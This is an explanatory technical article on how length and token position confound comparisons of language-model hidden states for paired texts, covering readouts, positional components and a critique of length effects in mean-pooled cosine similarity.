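# Length and token position as confounds when comparing language-model representations of paired texts

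## Paired texts, hidden states and the ways to read them

Researchers who study how a language model represents a property of text, such as negation or honesty, often create two versions of the same text that differ in that property. They run both through the model, compare the vectors it computes internally, and attribute the difference to the property. But the two versions usually differ in length too, and a change in length alters the vectors even when the meaning stays the same. Length is therefore a confound, and how much it distorts the comparison depends partly on how the researcher reduces each text to a form that can be compared.

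### Tokens, layers and causal masking

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Model families use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the same text can have a different number of tokens in different models. *Meaning Contracts* (2026), a study of how small refinements of a sentence move it in a model's internal space, reports average counts for the same sentences under several tokenizers, including 10.4 tokens for Qwen 2.5 3B and 11.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. The one-token gap also appears in the study's control sentences, which suggests that much of it comes from the start marker that some tokenizers place before every text.

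Take the pair "The door is open" and "The door is not open", with one token per word and no start marker:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | The | door | is | open | |
| Text B | The | door | is | not | open |

The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and then revises all the vectors in a series of steps called layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Here, $h_i(x)$ denotes the hidden state of the $i$-th token of text $x$ at the layer the researcher has picked. Within a layer, a token's vector takes in information from other tokens through attention, which is a weighted average. The model computes the weights from the vectors themselves, and they add up to one. A small network then processes each vector separately.

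Models that generate text also apply causal masking, which sets the attention weight on every later token to zero. The hidden state at position 3 can therefore depend only on tokens 1 to 3, so "The", "door" and "is" have the same hidden states in both texts at every layer, apart from rounding. The first difference appears at position 4. "Open" occurs in both texts, but its hidden state may differ because "not" precedes it, because it stands one place later, or because its attention spreads over five tokens instead of four. Only the effect of "not" is about meaning, and it can't be separated from the effects of the shift and the extra token using this pair alone.

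### Readouts and measures

Nobody can subtract a list of four vectors from a list of five. A readout is the rule that gets around this by turning the hidden states of a text into the vector or vectors that the researcher compares. Mean pooling averages over all $n$ tokens, and the last-token readout keeps only the final one:

$$r_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i(x), \qquad r_{\text{last}}(x) = h_n(x)$$

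Causal masking gives the final token its appeal, since no other position can draw on the whole text. A position-aligned readout avoids the reduction to one vector. The researcher lists the pairs of positions $P$ that correspond in texts $x$ and $y$, and compares only those:

$$h_j(y) - h_i(x) \quad \text{for each } (i,j) \in P$$

For the door sentences, $P$ is (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,5), and "not" is left out because it has no counterpart. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, build such a map automatically with difflib, a standard Python tool that finds matching stretches in two sequences. They use it to transfer attention patterns and token vectors from a clean prompt to a misspelled one. This works well when an edit changes a few words, but a free paraphrase may leave hardly any tokens with an obvious counterpart.

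*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) provides some theory for choosing a readout. For a simplified model with a single attention layer, it derives an upper bound on the probability that two similar inputs end up far apart after pooling. The bound has a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for averaging and a factor of 1 for the last token, where $n is the text length. At a given length, the bound for averaging is therefore lower by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This doesn't show that averages get steadier as texts get longer, because the bound also contains a constant that grows with $n$. Actual sensitivity may also be far below either bound.

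Once each text has a vector, the commonest measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. It ignores how large the vectors are.

A difference-of-means direction summarises a whole dataset. It is the average representation of one group of texts minus the average of the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} r(x) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} r(x)$$

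The product $r(x) \cdot d$ then gives any new text a score for how far it lies towards group $B$.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. If it succeeds on texts outside its training set, the label can be recovered from the vectors, though perhaps through a property correlated with it. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a token contains a given letter from the token's input embedding. A ten-character token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-character one, so a probe could do well by detecting the token's length. The study therefore matches the character lengths of positive and negative examples, which earlier work had not done.

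AUROC measures how well any such score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Why researchers use pairs, and who writes them

Two unrelated texts differ in topic, vocabulary, style and much else. A pair that shares nearly all its words holds most of this constant, and researchers hope the remaining difference is the property they want to study. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this hope is seldom quite justified, because changing a property also means changing some words. They call every edit a compound treatment, made up of the intended change and its wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded one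 sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the gender result by itself is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

Yang and colleagues study answers rather than hidden states. Their reasoning applies directly to hidden states, but their remedy applies less well. They compare each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same fraction of the tokens. This matches the size of the edit but not necessarily the length of the text, since a paraphrase can replace a tenth of the tokens and still be longer than the original. Their simpler baseline puts a fixed irrelevant sentence before the prompt, which would itself change the length in a study of hidden states.

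Language models now write many of these pairs, mainly because of scale. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) needed five paraphrases for each of 53,966 benchmark questions, too many to write by hand. Tran's *perturber* (2026) catalogs 68 meaning-preserving edits. Ordinary code handles the mechanical ones, such as typos and doubled spaces, and a language model does the rewording.

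Instructions to the rewriting model about length vary considerably between studies. The prompt in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) suggests a target of roughly 85–115% of the original word count, but the study does not reject rewrites for missing it. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) asks for sentences as close in word count as possible, but ranks this below fluency. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) asks for paraphrases that vary in length. Even a strict word limit would allow token counts to differ, since a misspelled word counts as one word but may become several tokens.

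### How much the edits change length

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models get them wrong. The paraphrases clearly tended to have more words than the originals, as expected from a prompt that recommends nested clauses, double negatives and indirect phrasing. Other rewriters shorten texts. In *CLEAR* (2025), models improved argumentative essays and reduced their character count by about a sixth. *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection* (2024) fed the output of the paraphrasing program DIPPER back into it for several rounds, and the texts kept getting shorter, while those from another program, BART, stayed about the same length. Genre also matters. In *Domain Regeneration* (2025), a Llama model's versions of news articles had longer sentences than the human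 originals, while its versions of Wikipedia articles had shorter ones.

| Edit | Unit | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words such as "um" | tokens, mean | 59 | 63 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Keyboard slips | tokens, mean | 59 | 62 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Swapped letters | tokens, mean | 59 | 62 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Doubled spaces | tokens, one example | 7 | 9 | Tran |
| Confusable word ("of" to "off") | tokens, one example | 20 | 20 | Tran |
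| Model improves an essay | characters, mean | 2116 | 1779 | *CLEAR* |
| DIPPER, first to fifth round | mean length | 23.82 | 16.38 | *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases* |
| Refinement, first to last level (Llama 3.2 3B) | tokens, mean | 11.4 | 11.8 | *Meaning Contracts* |

Some edits avoid the problem because they leave the token count unchanged. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) includes two such edits, replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and shuffling tokens within a window, but neither preserves meaning.

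*Meaning Contracts* is a borderline case. Its sentences grow by only 0.2 to 0.8 tokens from the first level of refinement to the last, and the paper concludes that length cannot explain its results. The small growth is weak evidence for that conclusion, because sentences get longer with refinement under every tokenizer. A better argument is that the control sentences grow by nearly as much as the refined ones (0.4 tokens in both sets for Llama and Qwen), so length should affect both sets similarly.

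### When length is a confound

Suppose, for simplicity, that a readout is the sum of a part that depends on content and a part $g(n)$ that depends on length. Averaged over $N$ pairs, length then contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[g(n_k^B) - g(n_k^A)\big]$$

to the difference between the groups. If chance decides which version of a pair is longer, the terms tend to cancel, and the sum shrinks towards zero at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. If version $B$ always has one token more, nothing cancels. The contribution settles at a fixed value, and collecting more pairs only makes the wrong answer more precise. A length confound is a difference of this second kind: it accompanies the property under study and could produce the measured effect by itself.

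Length effects can cancel across pairs only in quantities that can be positive or negative. A distance is never negative, and neither is the drop of a cosine below 1. If $B$ is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, both halves can lower the similarity, so even random length differences can make paraphrases look further apart than they are. A fair comparison is therefore with other pairs that have the same length differences.

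*LARFT* (2026), a study about training models to keep to a requested length, provides direct evidence that hidden states encode length in a form that a probe could use. It fits a regression that predicts the length of a response from the hidden state of its last token, and the prediction works from the shallow layers onward.

In some datasets, length correlates with the label only because of how the texts were produced. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), which aimed to detect machine-written coursework, the students' reflections averaged 440 characters and the machine-written ones 1,578 to 2,329. The paper names length as a possible confound. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often works as well as more elaborate methods for detecting a model's false statements. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), token count very strongly predicted whether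 a prompt called for reasoning or recall. Length is not part of what makes a text false or machine-written, so researchers can equalise it without losing any of the property they are studying.

Negation is harder to match for length because "not" adds a word. "The door is not open" and "The door is now open" have five tokens each, but comparing them contrasts "not" with "now" rather than a sentence with its plain negation. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) examines a property tied even more closely to length, the number of separate propositions in a sentence. Token count alone correlated with the human annotation at 0.81, higher than two of the study's three probes trained on sentence embeddings. With token count held constant, the probes still correlated at 0.40 to 0.49, while CPIDR, an established rule-based tool for counting propositions, fell below zero. The embeddings therefore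 hold some information beyond length. It is harder to say how much, because longer sentences do tend to contain more propositions, and holding token count constant also removes whatever the probes had rightly learned from that relationship.

Matching lengths may not settle whether length explains a difference, either. Zhu and colleagues tested whether typos hurt a model's arithmetic by breaking words into odd tokens or simply by lengthening the prompt. They added a control in which prompts were padded with neutral words to the same 62 tokens. On 500 questions, accuracy was 0.694 for clean prompts, 0.662 for padded ones, 0.642 with keyboard slips and 0.682 with swapped letters. They take this as evidence that broken words cause the harm, but padding lowered accuracy more than swapped letters did, and the gap between padding and keyboard slips is only ten questions. Their regression over 4,160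 examples is stronger evidence, since the effect of broken words grows after controlling for the change in token count.

Length can affect a comparison of hidden states in four ways. In an average, each added token reduces the weight of the others, so "The door is" makes up three quarters of one door sentence and three fifths of the other. An inserted token also moves every token after it to a later position, and hidden states have a positional component, a part that depends on the token's position. The first token is usually an attention sink, which receives a large share of attention whatever the token is, and its often enormous values count for less in the average of a longer text. The last token of a longer text has a later position and more text before it, even when it is the same word.

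## Position and content separated by averaging over many texts

Adding "not" to a sentence moves every later token one position along. A researcher can roughly isolate the effect of this shift by averaging the hidden states at each position over many unrelated texts. For example, the hidden states at position 5 in several thousand texts differ in content, but most of that content cancels in the average, leaving mainly the effect of the position.

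### Four parts of a hidden state

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, built a decomposition on this idea. They run $C$ texts of exactly $T$ tokens each through a model and pick a layer. The hidden state at position $t$ of text $x$ is then a sum of four vectors:

$$h_t(x) = \mu + p_t + a(x) + e_t(x)$$

Plain averages give the first three:

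$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{x,t} h_t(x), \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{x} h_t(x) - \mu, \qquad a(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t(x) - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every token. The positional component $p_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$. The context component $a(x)$ is the average over text $x$ minus $\mu$, and it mostly reflects the text's topic. The remainder $e_t(x)$ is what is left after subtracting the other three, and it includes much of what distinguishes one token from its neighbours.

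Here is a case with two texts of two tokens, and single numbers in place of vectors:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Text 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The global mean is 6, the positional components are +2 and −2, and the context components are +1 and −1. For the first token of text 1, the sum is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, but the actual value is 10, so the remainder is 1. The remainder isn't zero because the value drops by 6 between the two positions in text 1 and by only 2 in text 2, while the positional component includes only the average drop of 4.

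The reference texts must all have the same length, because otherwise the averages at late positions would come from a different set of texts than the averages at early positions. Paired texts rarely meet this condition, so a researcher has to estimate the positional components on other, longer texts. This is valid under causal masking because the hidden state at position 5 is the same whether the text stops there or runs to 512 tokens.

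A second condition is that content and position are unrelated in the reference texts. If every text began with "The", the average at position 1 would be the hidden state of "The", and the positional component would include the effect of that word as well as the effect of position.

### How large the positional component is

Song and Zhong applied the method to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. The texts were 512-token passages from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, and the main measurements used about 6,400 passages. Song and Zhong left out the first token because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results, so their figures don't cover the most unusual position.

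Their measure of size is a ratio. The numerator is the spread of the positional components along the direction in which they vary most, and the denominator is the spread of the complete hidden states along the direction in which those vary most. The results for web pages were:

| Model | Input | Level 1 | Level 6 | Level 9 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
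| BERT | 0.465 | 0.546 | 0.973 | 0.901 | 0.596 |
| BLOOM | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.297 | 0.300 | 0.589 |
| Llama 2 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.148 |

(The study lists 13 levels for every model, although BLOOM has 24 layers and Llama 2 has 32.)

The square of this ratio is a lower bound on the share of variation that position explains along its own strongest direction. This holds because everything else averages to zero at each position, so along any direction the variation due to position and the variation due to everything else add up to the total. The bound is 96% in GPT-2 at level 6. In Llama 2 it is only about 2%, so the true share could be almost anything above that.

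Llama 2's figures also need some caution because, from level 1 onward, nearly all of its positional variation lies along a single direction. This suggests that a few hidden states with enormous values may dominate the calculation even without the first token.

A probe that predicts position accurately wouldn't show how large the positional component is. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that a positional component can be easy to decode while contributing little of the variance.

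The component's shape is more consistent than its size. Song and Zhong estimate that the component occupies roughly 8 to 13 dimensions, out of 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2. Plotted along its two main directions, it forms a smooth curve, often a spiral. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) had already described a helix. Because the curve is smooth, neighbouring positions usually have similar components, so a shift of one place usually matters less than a shift of fifty.

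In GPT-2, the positional and context components are also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. In Llama 2, the average cosine is 0.19 to 0.32, so the components are harder to separate in the model that most resembles current ones.

### How position arises without position vectors

GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each position to the input, so a large positional component is no surprise. Llama 2 and most later models use rotary encoding instead. Attention scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector $q$ from the later token with a key vector $k$ from the earlier one. Rotary encoding first turns each vector through angles proportional to its position. If $R(i)$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

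$$\big(R(i)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(j)\,k\big) = q^{\top} R(j-i)\,k$$

and only the distance between the tokens counts. Nothing in this design writes an absolute position into the hidden state. But in Song and Zhong's table the ratio for Llama 2 rises from 0.038 at the input to 0.146 one level later.

One source of the positional component is the causal mask, combined with attention that weights some tokens more heavily than others. Suppose half of all tokens have a feature that attention weights heavily, and the output is 1 if at least one such token is available and 0 otherwise. The first token can attend only to itself, so its average output over many texts is 1/2. The second can attend to two tokens and averages 3/4, the third averages 7/8, and position $t$ averages $1 - 2^{-t}$. This average is a positional component that rises quickly and then levels off.

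In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated attention with such a preference on 10,000 random sequences and found the same early rise and plateau, with and without rotary encoding. They also showed that the preference is necessary, because if attention spreads evenly over all available tokens, the average output is the same at every position, so the mask alone produces no positional component in that layer.

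The first token is the other source. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) note that the first token never receives information from any other token. In models that put a start marker before every text, its hidden state is therefore identical in all texts at every layer, which they confirmed for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. All later tokens attend to this fixed vector, and its influence on each of them depends on how many other tokens compete for attention.

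Dong and colleagues tested the role of early tokens by deleting the positional part of what the first four tokens pass on through attention. In Llama 3 8B, the positional components of later tokens then had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.96 when the deletion covered tokens 32 to 256. For Qwen 1.5 7B the figures were 0.98 and 1.00, so the dependence on early tokens differs greatly between the two models. A variant of the test that replaced each positional vector with the average one, instead of deleting it, gave 0.21 for Llama 3, but it probably fed later tokens a vector that the first token never normally passes on.

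Encoders have no causal mask. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes on an encoder with rotary encoding explained only 6–32% of the variation in position, compared with up to 99% with absolute encoding. This fits the view that the causal mask produces much of the position information in models that have one, though a probe scored over 512 positions could miss an effect confined to the first ten.

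### How quickly the component levels off

Dong and colleagues found that after the first layer, only about the first four tokens have clearly distinct positional components. This was true in their own small models and in Llama 3 8B, Yi 9B and Qwen 1.5 7B. By the seventh layer of the small models, the components for all positions had spread out along a curve. Later positions can therefore be distinct in deeper layers even when they are not clearly distinct in early ones.

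Ruscio and colleagues report results by position, but for attention scores rather than hidden states. In 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, they predicted each score from the distance between the two tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions as predictors and measured how much more of the variation this explained.

| Position of the later token | 1–5 | 6–12 | 13–25 | 26–50 | 51–100 | 101–200 | 201–256 |
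|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The effect falls by a factor of about four after the fifth token and is small after the 25th. Removing the causal mask reduced it by 49% to 80% in the first five positions, depending on the model. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that depends on the mask to the normalisation of attention weights rather than to hidden states. But the model computes attention scores before normalising them, so the mask can affect the scores only through the hidden states of earlier layers. The table is therefore more relevant to hidden states than their explanation implies.

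It may also exaggerate how fast the effect of position fades. Attention treats the first token differently from all others, and that token appears in a third of all possible token pairs among the first five positions, but in fewer than one in a hundred beyond position 100.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the positional component itself in a model released in 2025 or 2026. The first token is still unusual in at least some models from those years. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first token's hidden state is 11 times the normal size at one layer of Gemma 3 12B.

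Some recent models, including Kimi K3, use no position encoding in their global attention layers and alternate these with layers that mix information more locally. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes could not recover absolute position from such hybrids. Its own experiments, on models of up to about 350 million parameters, indicate that the hybrids encode the distance between tokens instead. The positional component may well be smaller in these models, but nobody appears to have checked this for the first few tokens of a full-size model.

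Those tokens matter most for short paired texts, such as the door sentences and the ones in *Meaning Contracts*, because all their tokens fall in the range where position has its largest effect.

### The positional term in a comparison of two texts

To see what position contributes to a comparison, combine the context component and the remainder into one content term, $c_t(x) = a(x) + e_t(x)$. Let text $x$ have $n$ tokens and text $y$ have $m$, and let $P(n)$ be the average positional component over the first $n$ positions:

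$$P(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

The global mean cancels when one text is subtracted from the other. With mean pooling the difference is

$$r_{\text{mean}}(x) - r_{\text{mean}}(y) = \big[P(n) - P(m)\big] + \big[\bar{c}(x) - \bar{c}(y)\big]$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average content term of a text. With the last-token readout it is

$$r_{\text{last}}(x) - r_{\text{last}}(y) = \big[p_n - p_m\big] + \big[c_n(x) - c_m(y)\big]$$

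The first bracket in each line depends only on length. It is zero when $n = m$, and in general not otherwise.

The two readouts behave differently once the positional component has levelled off. Suppose $p_t$ equals a constant $L$ at every position after the $k$-th. For texts longer than $k$ tokens, $p_n - p_m$ is then zero. The average still includes the early tokens, however, and

$$P(n) - P(m) = S\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{k}(p_t - L)$$

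An unusual first token therefore affects every pooled comparison of unequal texts, though less and less as both get longer.

For example, if the positional components along a single direction are 8, 4, 2 and 1 at the first four positions and 0 at all later ones, then $S$ is 15.

| Tokens in shorter and longer text | Pooled difference (longer minus shorter) | Last-token difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | −0.75 | −1 |
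| 10 and 12 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 10 and 20 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 40 and 44 | −0.03 | 0 |

One extra token in a four-token sentence matters as much to the average as ten extra tokens in a ten-token one.

With mean pooling, $P(n)$ plays the role of the length effect $g(n)$. Adding more pairs cannot remove this effect when one group is always longer. If every plain sentence has four tokens and every negated one has five, the length difference contributes −0.75 to the difference-of-means direction. Suppose negation has no effect along this direction, and the content difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 3. With 25 pairs, the standard error is 0.6, so −0.75 could easily be chance. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.03, so the purely positional effect is 25 standard errors from zero. If a researcher then uses the direction to score new sentences, some will look negated because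 they are longer.

This can happen even when the lengths vary. In the example, $P(n)$ falls with every added token, so if the negated sentence is always longer, every pair contributes a negative term and none cancel. In a real model, $P(n)$ is a vector that moves along a curve. Terms from different lengths may point in different directions and partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel completely.

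Matching the groups' average length doesn't guarantee that their average positional terms match. If all texts in one group have 10 tokens, while half of the texts in the other have 5 and half have 15, both groups average 10 tokens. But the first group's average positional term is 1.5 and the second's is 2, because the short texts raise the average more than the long ones lower it.

### Subtracting the positional average

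A researcher can correct for position by subtracting the estimated $p_t$ from each hidden state before applying the readout. This removes $P(n)$ from a pooled vector and $p_n$ from a last-token one. In the numerical example, it eliminates the false effect of −0.75 without discarding or editing any texts.

There is some evidence that the model uses the subtracted vectors. Dong and colleagues took a model without position encoding, trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and replaced its positional vectors at one layer with stretched versions. On 4,096-token passages from books, this reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from above 1,000 to 15.6.

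But the remedy removes only the average effect of position. In the table of two texts, subtracting +2 and −2 turns text 1 from 10 and 4 into 8 and 6, and text 2 from 6 and 4 into 4 and 6. Text 1 still falls between the two positions and text 2 now rises, although the average change is zero. The remainder averages to zero at every position over the reference texts, but not necessarily over a subset such as negated sentences. If position affects negated sentences differently from the average reference text, the subtraction leaves that discrepancy in the difference between the groups.

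Little is known about how strong these interactions are. Song and Zhong call the remainder "not negligible" and leave its interactions to future work. Ruscio and colleagues found a clear case in Qwen 2.5 3B, which puts no start marker before a text, so an ordinary word comes first and acts as the attention sink. The identity of that word explained 91% and 86% of the main variation in what two attention heads passed on to a later token. An average over many first words cannot capture the effect of a particular word, so a paraphrase that opens with a different word keeps its own first-token effect after the average is subtracted.

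Position affects more than the average hidden state. In *Priors in Time* (2025), the number of dimensions that hidden states effectively occupy increased steadily with position, and the correlation between hidden states at different positions changed too. Subtracting the same vector from all hidden states at a position shifts them together without changing how they are spread out, so distances and similarities between texts can still depend on length.

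Removing a positional direction may accomplish even less than subtracting an average. When Ruscio and colleagues deleted the single direction that best predicted position in Llama 3.2 1B, the positional effect on attention scores fell by 3%, while zeroing 52 randomly chosen attention heads lowered it by 17%. The positional component occupies about ten dimensions in Song and Zhong's measurements, so one direction is a small part of it, and later layers may rebuild positional information removed from an earlier one.

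The paired dataset itself is the worst choice of reference texts. In the door example, only negated sentences reach position 5, so the average there is the average representation of a negated sentence's final token. Subtracting it would remove the effect of negation that those final tokens share, which is the effect a last-token comparison was meant to measure.

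## Code and translation pairs compared by mean-pooled cosine

Even if position had no effect on hidden states, the cosine between two averages would tend to rise with text length, because random variation between tokens cancels out more in a longer average. Mitra and Kumar derive a formula for this rise in their May 2026 preprint, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. They argue that it undermines published claims that language models represent other languages close to English, and other programming languages close to Python. The formula is sound for the simple case it describes, but it implies the opposite of what they conclude about Python, and the measure they recommend instead of cosine also depends on the number of tokens.

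### How averaging raises the cosine

Hidden states in most language models are anisotropic, meaning that they cluster around a common direction instead of spreading evenly over all directions. Two tokens from unrelated texts therefore have a positive cosine, often above 0.5 according to work that Mitra and Kumar cite. They model a token's hidden state as

$$h_i(x) = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon_i$$

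Here $\mu$ is the global mean, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random vector with $d$ independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of this noise. The model leaves out the positional component and anything that the tokens of one text share with each other but not with other texts.

Averaging $m$ such tokens keeps $\mu$ and divides the noise by $\sqrt{m}$. The squared length of the average is then about

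$$\|r_{\text{mean}}(x)\|^2 \approx \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{m}$$

For a second text $y$ with $n$ tokens, the noise in the two averages is unrelated. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $\mu$, so the product $r_{\text{mean}}(x) \cdot r_{\text{mean}}(y)$ is about $\|\mu\|^2$. Dividing by the two lengths gives

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

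The quantity $\rho$ is the size of the noise in one token relative to the shared mean. The cosine increases with both $m$ and $n$, and approaches 1 as both texts get longer.

Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on 200 pairs of random sequences with $d = 4096$, $\|\mu\| = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, which makes $\rho$ about 41. For two sequences of 100 tokens, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71. Shortening one to 50 tokens lowers this to 0.62, and lengthening one to 333 instead raises it to 0.79. The sequences have no meaning and don't come from a model, so this effect of length comes from averaging.

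It is less clear that the random sequences resemble hidden states. Mitra and Kumar's derivation starts from the assumption that $\|\mu\|$ is much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but in their experiment the two values are 10 and 64. The formula puts the cosine between two single tokens at $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.02 for these sequences and nowhere near 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 between tokens corresponds to $\rho = 1$, and the assumption in the derivation to a value far below 1:

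| $\rho$ | Two single tokens | 4 and 5 tokens | 100 and 50 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.816 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| 41 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.795 |

At $\rho = 1$, halving one of two 100-token texts lowers the cosine by only 0.005. The effect is much larger for short texts such as the door sentences, where the cosine between two averages from the same distribution is only about 0.8.

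The table also contradicts Mitra and Kumar's claim that the effect grows with anisotropy. They treat $\rho$ as a measure of anisotropy, but its denominator contains the mean, so strongly anisotropic states have a small $\rho$. For two texts of equal length $n$, the cosine responds most to a given percentage change in length when $\rho = n$. The cosine stays close to 1 when $\rho$ is much smaller than $n$, and close to 0 when $\rho$ is much larger.

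### Content that averaging does not remove

Mitra and Kumar write that the cosine rises with length regardless of content. That is true of their model because it has no content. To add some, give each text a vector $a(x)$ that all its tokens share, like the context component in Song and Zhong's decomposition:

$$h_i(x) = \mu + a(x) + \sigma\,\varepsilon_i$$

The average of a very long text now approaches $\mu + a(x)$ rather than $\mu$. Suppose the content vectors of both texts have length $A$ and are perpendicular to $\mu$, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. Then

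$$\cos \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2 + cA^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + A^2 + \sigma^2 d/m}\;\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + A^2 + \sigma^2 d/n}}$$

With the synthetic values from before and $A = 10$, so that content is as large as the shared mean, the result is:

| Tokens in the two texts | Same content ($c = 1$) | Unrelated content ($c = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 100 and 333 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
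| Both very long | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Length changes the cosine in both columns, but related texts score higher than unrelated ones at every length. The gap widens with length because averaging removes noise and preserves content. A high cosine between two long texts can therefore still be informative if unrelated texts of the same lengths score lower.

Paired texts are a harder case because, if every pair consists of two versions of the same text, $c$ is always close to 1 and there is little variation in content to measure. Length could then account for most of the variation in cosine, even if its absolute effect is small.

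### Length and "Python proximity"

The main experiment uses HumanEvalPack, a set of 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Mitra and Kumar ran the solutions through four code models and averaged the results over the middle half of the layers. They measured "Python proximity", which for a Java solution, for example, is its similarity to the Python solution minus its average similarity to the solutions in the remaining languages.

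They then tried to predict Python proximity from the length ratio, which is the smallest token count divided by the largest, so a ratio of 1 means equal lengths. The slopes are standardised, so a slope of 0.86 means that Python proximity rises by 0.86 standard deviations when the length ratio rises by one standard deviation.

| Model | Variance explained by length ratio | 95% interval | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
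| CodeLlama 7B | 72% | 62–80% | 0.86 |
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 75% | 66–81% | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 67% | 54–76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 52% | 36–67% | 0.74 |

Mitra and Kumar also included the proportion of tokens the solutions share and the difference in their syntax-tree depth. These two predictors added at most one percentage point.

The association is strong, but their explanation of it has the wrong sign. They note that Python solutions have the fewest tokens on average and say that this inflates Python's similarity to other languages. According to their own formula, a shorter text has a *lower* cosine with everything else. Write $f(n) = 1/\sqrt{1+\rho/n}$, so that the cosine of two texts is $f(m)f(n)$. The Python proximity of a language $L$ is then

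$$f(n_L)\,\big[f(n_{\text{Python}}) - \bar{f}\,\big]$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f$ over the other languages. Since $f$ increases with length, the bracket is negative whenever Python is the shortest. With $\rho = 41$ and 150 tokens in each of the other languages, the formula gives:

| Python tokens | Length ratio | Python proximity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | −0.039 |
| 120 | 0.80 | −0.020 |
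| 150 | 1.00 | 0 |

Python proximity rises with the length ratio, as it does in the four models, but it goes from a negative value to zero. If averaging produces this slope, then Python's compactness has lowered its measured similarity to the other languages, and correcting for length should make Python look more central.

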